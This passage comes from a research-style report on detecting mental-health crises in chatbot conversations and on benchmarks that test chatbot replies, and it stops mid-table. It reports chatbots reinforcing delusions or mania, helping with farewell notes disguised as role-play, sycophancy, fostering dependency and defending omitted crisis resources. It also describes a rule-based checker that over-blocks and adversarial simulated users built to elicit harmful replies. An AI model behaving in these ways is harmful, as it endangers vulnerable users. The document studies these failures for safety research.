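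Because real crises are rare, Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on synthetic conversations. They wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinicians, and language models played the patient and the therapist. GLM-4.6, which had played the patient, then labelled about 38% of the 5,812 user messages unsafe. It could see the whole conversation, including later messages, when it labelled each one. The team chose this method to get better labels. It may train MindGuard to flag early hints of risk, but it may also train it to flag messages whose danger is apparent only in hindsight.

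In the test conversations, ten psychologists played patients and talked to a chatbot for 25 minutes at a time. Three other psychologists labelled each user message based on the conversation up to that point, and the final label was decided by majority vote.

| | Total | Unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 1,134 | About 42 | 3.7% |
| Conversations | 67 | 17 | 25.4% |

The second share is much larger because a single unsafe message makes a conversation count as unsafe. The unsafe conversations averaged about 2.5 unsafe messages, so a detector often had more than one chance to catch the risk.

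The table compares detectors at the threshold where each catches 90% of the unsafe messages.

| Detector | AUROC | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, larger version | 0.982 | 3.1% |
| MindGuard, smaller version | 0.981 | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, larger version | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 0.960 | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 0.795 | 82.2% |

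The first four AUROC values are close, but the false alarm counts differ more. On this test set, the larger MindGuard and Llama Guard 3 would each raise about 38 correct alarms, with about 34 false alarms for MindGuard and 72 for Llama Guard 3.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. At 3.1% per message, a harmless conversation with 17 user messages would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, which would lower that chance, but it would still be well above 3.1%.

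The test is small enough that a few different labels could change the ranking, since catching 90% of 42 messages means missing about four. All three psychologists agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57, because most messages were safe and easy to agree on. The detectors also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading the conversation history. Llama Guard 3 did fairly well once the researchers gave it their own categories and some examples.

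Farinhas and colleagues then connected the detectors to chatbots, so that an alarm triggered an instruction to address the crisis. In simulated conversations with GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the smaller MindGuard reduced the share in which the chatbot continued without any safety response from 25.1% to 7.6%. But GLM-4.6 also graded these conversations and had labelled MindGuard's training data, so some of the improvement may reflect consistency between GLM-4.6's labels and its grades.

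### A detector that also guides the reply

In the cases of Brooks and Raine, software could flag the messages, but the flags apparently changed nothing. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step system that connects such flags to the chatbot's next reply.

1. **Flag.** A small classifier, trained with the MindGuard method, reads the user's message and the earlier turns. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
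2. **Check.** If the classifier flags the message, OpenAI's model GPT-5-chat compares it with a written clinical policy. It can dismiss the flag if the user was exaggerating, speaking figuratively, or describing a past event with no sign of current danger.
3. **Guide.** If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the chatbot gets instructions for its reply. It should acknowledge what the user said, express concern, give a crisis line if the danger is imminent, and continue the conversation. If the message is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means.

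The check can remove many false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. On single prompts from a public dataset, the classifier alone flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Adding the check reduced this to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell from 0.888 to 0.877. On Reddit posts about mental health, the false alarm rate fell less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

To test the system in longer conversations, Areias and colleagues turned Reddit posts into 200 patient profiles. A language model played these patients in conversations with GPT-5-chat or an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. Five psychologists labelled 662 transcripts, with at least three reading each one. A message counted as unsafe if at least one psychologist saw a risk that called for action. The detection results cover the 400 conversations with the system switched on, of which 264 were unsafe.

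| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Single user message | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Both rows describe the same alarms. If a conversation has three unsafe messages and the system flags only the last, it has caught the conversation but missed two of the three messages. The first row is relevant for deciding which conversations a person should review. The second matters more for guiding replies, but once the system has confirmed a risk, it keeps its guidance in place for later turns, so the most serious misses are those before the first alarm.

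The guidance improved the replies, according to the psychologists' ratings. The estimated chance of a proper response to the risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Without guidance, the usual fault was too weak a response, such as mentioning help in general terms or returning too soon to ordinary conversation. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat, and the psychologists agreed only moderately on what a proper response was. They rated replies only in unsafe conversations, so the trial doesn't show how false alarms affected users who were in no danger.

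The results also depend on how many psychologists must see a risk for it to count. When Areias and colleagues required a majority, conversation-level specificity fell to 0.70 and sensitivity rose to 0.98, although the system's alarms hadn't changed. Alarms about self-harm were still all correct, but the precision of alarms about harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55. For many of the alarms about harm to others, only a minority of the psychologists had seen a danger.

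Sword Health, a digital health company, paid for the trial and employs all but one of its authors, as well as the MindGuard team. It has an interest in good results. The five psychologists came from outside the company and didn't know that the study was comparing two versions of a chatbot. Sword Health has published the transcripts but not the code, so others can check the labels.

The invented patients are a bigger problem. Their instructions were to share what was relevant to their story, whereas a real person may avoid the subject or stop replying. High scores on synthetic conversations don't always carry over to human ones. In tests on the misuse of chatbots, Mishra and colleagues found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of almost 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people. Another filter, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997, so the synthetic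 scores didn't show which filter would do worse on human conversations.

### How late the alarm comes

Detection delay is the number of turns between the first sign of risk, as judged by experts, and the detector's first alarm. If the first sign comes at turn *e* and the first alarm at turn *a*, the delay is

*D* = *a* − *e*.

A negative delay means that the detector raised an alarm before the experts did. If it never raises one, the delay is undefined, so an average delay means little without the number of misses.

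In the trial by Areias and colleagues, the first alarm came at these times compared with the first message that any psychologist had marked as unsafe:

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 1.9% |
| At the same message | 146 | 55.3% |
| One message later | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more messages later | 55 | 20.8% |
| Never | 21 | 8.0% |

These delays count only the user's messages, so a delay of two means that the chatbot answered twice without guidance after the first sign of risk. Suppose that in Lena's invented conversation, an expert placed the first sign at turn 3, where she mentions her sleeplessness, and the first alarm came at turn 8. The delay would be three of her messages.

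Psychologists also disagree about when a risk begins. When at least two of them saw a risk in a conversation, they chose the same message 61.3% of the time and were more than one message apart 25.4% of the time. The detector's timing was not much worse. It was late far more often than early, partly because Areias and colleagues compared it with whichever psychologist had reacted first. By that standard, most psychologists would look slow too. A fairer test would leave out one psychologist at a time and compare both that person and the detector with the others.

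Early messages sometimes don't contain enough evidence of risk. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested language models on Chinese group chats and varied how much of the conversation they were given. The models were poor at recognising suicide attempts, the most serious cases, until they had most of the conversation, when they did much better. A detector that waits for that much text will be more accurate but may be too late to help.

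### A score for accuracy and delay together

Lowering the threshold usually produces earlier alarms and more false ones. *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (Losada and Crestani, 2016) proposed a measure for comparing such choices, early risk detection error (ERDE). In the paper's task, a program reads a person's Reddit posts in order and decides at some point whether the person may be depressed. Each decision receives a penalty, and the program's score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

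| Decision | Person at risk | Person not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after *k* messages | *c*ₜₚ × *lc*ₒ(*k*) | *c*_fp |
| No alarm | *c*_fn | 0 |

The cost of delay is

*lc*ₒ(*k*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)),

where *k* is the number of messages the program has read and *o* is a deadline that the researchers choose. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains *o* as the point after which a correct alarm counts as an error. The formula is slightly more gradual than that, since the cost factor is 0.5 at the deadline and 0.95 three messages later.

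Losada and Crestani suggest a penalty of 1 for a miss, and up to 1 for a late alarm if late help is no better than none. For a false alarm, they suggest a penalty equal to the share of people at risk, such as 0.01 if that share is 1%. Two useless programs then get almost the same score. A program that never raises an alarm has an average penalty of 0.01, because it misses the 1% of people who are at risk. A program that flags everyone at the first message also has an average penalty of about 0.01, nearly all of it from false alarms.

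The following cases are invented. All three users are at risk, and the deadline is five messages.

| Case | First sign of risk | First alarm | Detection delay | ERDE cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign, slow alarm | Message 2 | Message 4 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Late sign, immediate alarm | Message 12 | Message 12 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Early sign, no alarm | Message 2 | None | No value | 1 |

In the second case the detector could not have done better, but ERDE penalizes it almost as heavily as a miss because *k* starts at the beginning of the record. That makes sense if the person was already depressed when the record began, but a chatbot user may start by asking for a recipe and first mention suicide at message 12.

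*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a related problem with a dataset in which everyone was already at some risk, so the task was to recognise when a user crossed a critical threshold. The researchers suggest this may help explain why most teams did badly on measures such as ERDE. Another measure, latency-weighted F1, combines F1 with the typical number of posts a program reads before a correct alarm. According to *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022), a program gets full marks for speed only if it decides at the first post, so the same difficulty remains.

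For chatbots, developers could keep the ERDE formula but replace *k* with the detection delay *D*. With a deadline of two messages, the penalty would be 0.12 for an immediate alarm, 0.50 for a delay of two messages, and 0.88 for a delay of four. Developers would still need experts to mark the first sign of risk. Experts often choose different messages, so it would be better to calculate the score separately for each expert and report the range.

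### One detector for each behaviour

A suicidal message needs an immediate response, but dependence on a chatbot usually has no single moment of crisis. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a separate detector for each of the 14 overreliance behaviours in their Taxonomy of Relational Risks. They used three open language models rather than training new classifiers, giving each model a description of the behaviour and asking whether a message showed it. In some tests, they also gave the models seven labelled examples from other users. The models ran on the researchers' own computers, so the donated conversations never went to an outside company.

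Each test set had one message with the behaviour for every four without it. To make the test harder, half of the messages without it showed a different overreliance behaviour. The models could see up to five turns before and five turns after each message. Nguyen and colleagues considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and at least 0.80 on average across both classes. Twelve of the 14 behaviours met this standard with at least one combination of model and prompt. The table gives the best F1 for seven of the behaviours.

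| Behaviour | Instances | Conversations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Relying on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Treating it as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Needing other people less | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

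The perfect score comes from seven messages in four conversations, so it is weak evidence about other users. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best combination for each behaviour using the same data they used to calculate the scores.

The two behaviours that detectors handled poorly are among those that best fit the definition of overreliance as compulsive or exclusive. More examples might help detectors recognise users who say they need other people less, but might not help with compulsive use, because the evidence may be in how often someone opens the app rather than in what they write.

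These detectors use five later turns, which limits how a company could use them. They could help someone review a conversation afterwards, but a live detector would have to either wait for those turns, delaying every alarm, or work without them. The published scores don't show how well it would work without them.

Microsoft researchers built similar detectors for the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a company can't observe psychological harm in its chat records but can count the chatbot behaviours that may lead to it. Their eight behaviours include claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs them, presenting itself as better than human relationships, and promising to agree whatever happens. A classifier that takes little compute selects suspicious replies, and a language model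 checks them. Average precision across the eight behaviours was 0.86, and average sensitivity was 0.76.

Those scores come from synthetic conversations that one person labelled, and the researchers included extra examples of the rare behaviours. The detectors were weakest on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. When the team applied the detectors to conversations from earlier research on delusions, flagged replies appeared next to each other far more often than chance would produce. A run of flagged replies could therefore help to distinguish a persistent pattern from a single affectionate remark.

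Some evidence suggests that scoring exchanges separately can work. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model judge scored each user message and the chatbot's reply without the earlier turns. The average of these scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. This cheaper method may often be enough for comparing chatbots, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show how earlier turns change the meaning of an exchange, as happened in the invented conversation about heart tablets.

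### Rules for what a reply must contain

Detecting a risk in the user's message doesn't establish whether the chatbot's reply left out something important. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to write a standard for this. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules:

1. If the user is in crisis or talks about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
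2. If the user's problems are at least moderately severe, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
3. The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
4. If the subject is self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not set a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

The first two rules cover omissions. They also set a strict deadline, because the referral has to come in the very next reply.

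A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the exchange, such as whether the user mentions lethal means. A text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the American emergency number 988 or 911. A program then applies the rules to these answers. It can pass the reply, add a line recommending professional help, or replace the reply with a standard message. The researchers checked the rules against all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. A reviewer can trace each verdict to a rule and the facts behind it.

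For comparison, the team gave the same language model the rules in plain words and asked it to judge replies directly. The two methods agreed in only 104 of 294 exchanges (35.4%). In 55 of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, the model judge flagged a crisis resource as missing. When the researchers asked the same model whether the reply contained such a resource, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55. Fox and colleagues similarly found that a model checked medical notes for omissions better after they broke the task into small questions.

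However, the rule-based system raised more false alarms than the model judge. Among 81 exchanges in which the clinicians saw no violation of the crisis rule, it flagged 48.1%, while the model judge flagged 28.4%. Each method missed two of the 13 real violations. The rule-based system was overcautious mainly because it assumed the worst whenever the model couldn't determine a fact. On 500 borderline health questions that most safety filters had judged harmless, a revision of the system raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase came from rewording the factual questions, which left more of them without a clear answer.

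After that revision, the system left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged and added a referral to 364. A user who sees a referral under most answers may stop reading the referrals. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for users. The system also reads only one exchange at a time.

### How many alarms would be right

About 92% of the alarms in the trial by Areias and colleagues were correct at the conversation level. But 66% of their conversations were unsafe, which no ordinary chatbot service would expect. If *p* is the share of unsafe conversations, *S* the sensitivity and *C* the specificity, then

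precision = *pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)).

Suppose that 1% of conversations are unsafe and that sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.92 and 0.85. In 100,000 conversations, the detector would produce these results:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 920 | 14,850 | 15,770 |
| No alarm | 80 | 84,150 | 84,230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only about 6% of the alarms would be correct, or about 3% using the results for the majority labels. At five minutes each, the 15,770 alarms would take staff more than 1,300 hours to review. To make half the alarms correct without losing sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

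The 6% is an illustration, not a forecast. The safe conversations in the trial also came from posts about mental health, and everyday requests, such as for a recipe, would probably cause fewer false alarms. On a mental-health app, more than 1% of conversations may be unsafe. Either difference would raise the precision.

The detectors for overreliance face the same problem. Users let the chatbot judge their feelings or decisions in 87 of the 12,726 user turns that Nguyen and colleagues coded, or 0.7%, compared with 20% of the messages in the test. A hypothetical detector for this behaviour with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.98 would have a precision of 92% in the test but only about 24% at the natural rate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't carry over to ordinary use.

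Whether 6% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it prompts the chatbot to ask users whether they are safe, about 16 people will be asked unnecessarily for each person who needed the question, which many companies could accept. If it sends a report to a parent or the police, about 16 reports will be unjustified for each justified one, and some of the unjustified reports could do serious harm.

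### Risks that build up between conversations

Neither MindGuard nor the system from Areias and colleagues tracks a user across separate conversations, as both teams acknowledge. Their tests couldn't have measured this, because the chatbots kept no memory from one conversation to the next.

Social media researchers have worked with much longer records. Losada and Crestani collected Reddit posts from 137 people who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression and from 755 other people. The first group's posts spanned an average of 578 days per person. A detector could read a chatbot user's history in the same way. But the labels apply to each person rather than to particular posts, and the date of diagnosis was often uncertain, so the collection can't be used to measure how soon after the first sign of depression a program raised an alarm.

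In the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues had, donors whose files had usable dates averaged 27.6 sessions, but the median was only two. A few heavy users supplied most of the long histories, and that is too few people to test whether a detector can recognise growing dependence.

Such a detector would also need to keep a record of intimate conversations, or at least of the alarms they caused. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance and that a company might use the record to increase engagement. A list of users who feel lonely without the chatbot could help a safety team decide whom to encourage to seek out other people, but it could also help a marketing team find the users most likely to pay for a subscription.

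## Tests with simulated users: how chatbots respond as distress unfolds

After a detector flags a risk, the chatbot still has to respond. Researchers test these responses with simulated users, which are language models that play a person in a conversation, to avoid exposing people in crisis to an unproven chatbot. Real conversations all differ, so having the same simulated person talk to dozens of chatbots also makes their responses easier to compare.

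### How the tests work

Most of these tests have four steps.

1. Researchers write a profile that describes the person's problems, what the person wants, and how openly they talk about it.
2. A language model receives the profile as instructions and writes the user's messages.
3. The chatbot replies to each message until the conversation reaches a set length or meets some other stopping rule.
4. Clinicians or a model judge grade the last reply, every reply or the whole transcript against a written standard.

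Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe much the same process for VERA-MH, Spring Health's test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They simulate conversations, judge them, and then rate the chatbot.

Four large tests from 2026 made different choices at these steps. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 200 patients whose risks could emerge gradually. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, used messages written in advance by clinicians instead of a simulated user, so the messages don't change in response to what the chatbot says.

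*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* presents the fourth test, SIM-VAIL. Its adversarial simulated users are told to stay in character while trying to draw the chatbot into a harmful reply. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 7, 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

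| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length of a conversation | Chatbots tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's evaluation | Language model, 157 profiles | About 20 messages on average | 77 model variants |
| DistressBench | Clinicians, in advance | One user message, or nearly always three | 25 models |
| K-Bench | Language model, 200 profiles | Up to 20 talk turns | 33 models in 125 configurations |
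| SIM-VAIL | Adversarial language model, 30 profiles | Up to 10 exchanges | 9 models |

### Obvious crises and disguised ones

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 chatbot conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges graded the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

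The tested models came out between May 2024 and July 2026, and the newer ones did markedly better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Transluce chose many difficult cases.

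Most of the remaining problems occurred when the chatbot treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes. Role-play about suicide caused similar problems. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study* (2026).

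The sign that a story is really about the user is usually in earlier turns, as it was in Setzer's role-play, and a message filter does not read those turns. A chatbot that had read them could ask whether the story is about the user, and someone who was writing a novel could answer in a few seconds.

Clinicians found a similar pattern in role plays for the company mpathic. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did worse in a second test, on eating disorders, in which users often presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness, so a chatbot could praise a user's discipline at the gym without breaking any rule about self-harm.

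OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies. OpenAI developed its own test with more than 80 licensed experts and included everyday subjects such as stress and difficult relationships, where a good reply also has to respect the user's agency. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. The range of languages is an advantage over DistressBench and K-Bench, which are both in English. OpenAI makes one of the chatbots people will want to compare on this test, but it has released the benchmark openly, so others can run it.

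### What the 35% in DistressBench means

Each DistressBench conversation has its own checklist, with about ten criteria on average. A language model drafted most of the checklists from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then rewrote them, rewording 88.5% of the drafted criteria and adding many more. Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 to 20. Three model judges vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets it, which gives a value *v* of 1 or 0. The reply's score is

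Σ*wv* / Σ*w*.

Suppose a checklist gives 20 points for naming a crisis line, 10 for recognising the danger and 5 for a warm tone. A warm reply that recognises the danger but names no crisis line scores 15 out of 35 points, or 43%.

The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. The clinicians' own model replies scored 98.7%, but their writers had the checklist in front of them. The results differ greatly between the seven groups of criteria:

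| Criteria | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models score close to the maximum for avoiding harmful content, the only row that message filters are designed for. The low figure for disclaimers should be read with some caution, because the drafting software put a disclaimer criterion into every checklist and the clinicians agreed poorly on whether replies met it. De-escalation is a more serious weakness. Several models were compassionate in over 85% of cases but calmed the situation in fewer than half.

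Longer replies also tended to score higher. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. A checklist gives credit for every useful sentence, but someone in acute distress may not read such a long reply.

Press coverage focused on referrals, with Nix (2026) reporting in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The underlying finding is narrower. In 36,337 conversations, the models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, and in 12,824 of these (35.3%), the last reply missed at least one criterion about resources. A reply could miss a criterion by leaving out a particular crisis service or safety step, even if it gave a different helpline.

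To find out what these replies lacked, Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of the 12,824 conversations. The chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. In 18% the last reply offered no such route, and in 5.5% no reply did. Across all the recognised crises, these shares imply that roughly 6% ended with a reply that offered no route to help and about 2% never included one. The usual fault was an overly general or incomplete referral.

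In one case a filter caused the omission. The model's service returned an empty reply in 7.5% of the conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that looked only for harmful replies would not have flagged any of these empty ones.

Chatbots did less well at avoiding undesirable behaviour in a broader test. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models on subjects that included learning, relationships and health. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting the user's own learning and skills, and a model can fail at this by doing too much of the user's thinking, even if it seldom writes anything forbidden.

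### Whether longer conversations are worse

On DistressBench, the models averaged 74.2% on the 299 single prompts and 68.5% on the 419 longer conversations. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o, which the Raine complaint cites, were also lower for longer conversations.

The DistressBench gap does not prove that the models got worse as conversations went on. The two sets contain different scenarios, and the longer ones may be harder or have stricter checklists. The judges also gave credit only for the last reply. If they had counted criteria that an earlier reply met, the models would have satisfied 13.5% more criteria. All of that gain would be in the longer conversations, and it looks large enough to erase the gap of about six points.

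Rein and colleagues tried to measure the decline directly by having clinicians grade every turn. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.03), although they reached 0.64 on the final replies. The researchers dropped the analysis. Measuring detection delay involves the same difficulty.

Other tests suggest that chatbots can respond badly in long conversations. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) found that 12 models all averaged below 4 out of 6 in simulated therapy, and did worse in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients. Rein and colleagues also had trained testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded violations in 18 of them, most often sycophancy (15), emotional dependency (10) and reinforcement of psychosis (10). But the testers were trying to make the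 model fail, and 20 conversations with one model are weak evidence of how others behave.

In K-Bench, by contrast, the leading models scored above 95 out of 100 on a combined measure of risk handling, and scores fell by less than half a point from low-severity cases to cases of imminent danger. The conversations ran for up to 20 turns and covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse.

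Scoring explains part of the contrast, because the same cautious behaviour could score well in one test and badly in the other. If a K-Bench conversation reached its limit before the chatbot got to safety planning or a referral, Vowels and colleagues marked those items as not applicable, so the chatbot lost no points for them. In DistressBench, a chatbot that uses its last reply to ask a careful question about the user's plans may lose points for every resource it hasn't yet mentioned.

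K-Bench does show a weakness in that questioning. Models averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, such as by asking how immediate the danger was and what might protect the user. The lowest exploration score was 22.1, and a model that weak could sound supportive throughout without finding out whether the user was in immediate danger.

### Support that feeds the problem

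A chatbot's ordinary support can strengthen the process that makes a particular user ill. SIM-VAIL looks for this harm, which the researchers call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. A chatbot's failure to ask a question or offer a helpline would not explain it.

In an invented example, a man entering a manic episode tells a chatbot that he needs only three hours of sleep and has a plan for a company. The chatbot praises his energy and helps with the plan. Encouraged, he mentions resigning on Monday, and the chatbot drafts the letter. Many users would welcome each reply, so the harm comes from the replies in combination.

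The researchers looked for such loops by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, becoming dependent on the chatbot or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A model judge scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

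Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. That last group generally got safe replies, except when their aim was dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Scores were significantly lower when the researchers gave the same six aims to psychologically healthy simulated users, so the requests alone do not explain the results.

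Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply in those involving mania and psychosis. The test design explains some of this increase. The simulated user kept looking for a weak point, and the conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had found one, so a failed conversation was bound to end badly. One group of conversations stayed safe throughout, and in another the chatbot's behaviour got worse and then recovered.

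A further experiment is better evidence that the chatbot's own replies drive the loop. According to the University of Oxford, later exchanges became safer when researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation. Flagging a concerning reply early would therefore be more useful than flagging one late, even if the early reply did little harm by itself.

### When a referral helps

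DistressBench counts a missing resource as a fault whenever the clinician who wrote the checklist asked for it. This is reasonable because a user can close the app after any reply, and a person who is in danger tonight needs a phone number for help more than an interesting conversation. Rein and colleagues grade the last reply because it is the one the user is left with.

The rule is harder to defend when the chatbot has already given the number and the user can scroll up to find it. In 21% of the longer conversations among the 200 examined, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but did not repeat it at the end. Repeating it might still help someone whose danger has increased, though the many referrals that OpenAI counted in Raine's conversations suggest that repetition has limits.

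Referrals can also feel like dismissal. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested the open model OLMo-2-32b and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signals of suicide risk. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and the study warns that it may discourage people from seeking help or leave them feeling abandoned. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and receives only a phone number may not disclose them again. Even a kindly worded referral did not help the woman in the donated conversations who could not afford a therapist.

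These objections concern referrals that end the conversation or ignore what the user can do, and they do not show that omitting the crisis line is better. A chatbot can give the number, ask whether the user is safe, and keep talking. The protocol in the trial by Areias and colleagues required roughly this.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models left things out because they couldn't tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. They showed each of 22 models pairs of replies, pairing one of its own that had missed a criterion with another that had met it. The models did not know which was which. Only 4.1% of the lost points involved a model failing to tell the two apart even when given the criterion. For 85%, the model identified the complete reply when given the criterion but did not choose it as the better message without the criterion. In 39.4% of the written explanations for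 cases about resources, the model explicitly defended the omission.

The models preferred their own reply in 92.8% of pairs of similar length, so their preference is poor evidence about what helps a person and does not justify the omission. Their preference does suggest that developers could change the behaviour by choosing a standard and training for it, without waiting for more capable models. One deployed model already met 86.6% of the resource criteria.

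Urgency should probably decide whether a chatbot first gives a crisis line or asks a question. If someone mentions a method and a time, the next reply should include a crisis line, because the person could die without it and including it unnecessarily does little harm. If someone says that life feels pointless lately, a question may be more useful than a number, because the answer shows what kind of help to suggest. If someone has ignored three referrals, it is useful to ask what stopped them from calling. Tests with simulated users cannot settle how well any of this works, because a simulated user cannot call a crisis line.

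Consumer apps may avoid some of the conflict by showing a banner with crisis resources next to the reply, which leaves the chatbot free to respond to the person. Tests that use a developer's programming interface (API) may miss the banner and so make referrals look rarer than they are for ordinary users.

Transluce could compare the models' behavior in the apps and through the API because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. Apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps, so any other safeguards there apparently did little to improve the replies. GPT-4o and other older models are now available only through APIs, so Transluce could not test them in the apps, where most people had used them.

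### How closely the simulations resemble people

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real users by converting short passages from each into numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring the distance between them. The two groups overlapped substantially. However, the real passages came from 50 spoken conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, in studies that had excluded anyone at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of simulated patients who are not in danger, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o can convincingly play a suicidal person.

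The clinicians who assessed SIM-VAIL read conversations about serious illness. They rated the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a transcript can seem realistic and still differ from real conversations in ways a reader wouldn't notice. Real people fall silent, change the subject or leave after a clumsy reply. Others reveal the danger only after several evenings, which a test that ends after 20 turns would miss. This limitation matters most when testing for dependence.

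Clinicians wrote the user messages in DistressBench, which makes the wording more credible, but the messages are fixed in advance, so the third is the same whether the chatbot's second reply was kind or insulting. Transluce tried to make its simulations more realistic by drawing on anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

All of these tests depend on model judges, because clinicians could not read 50,000 transcripts. Three of the studies compared their judges with clinicians:

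| Study | Measure | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.64 |
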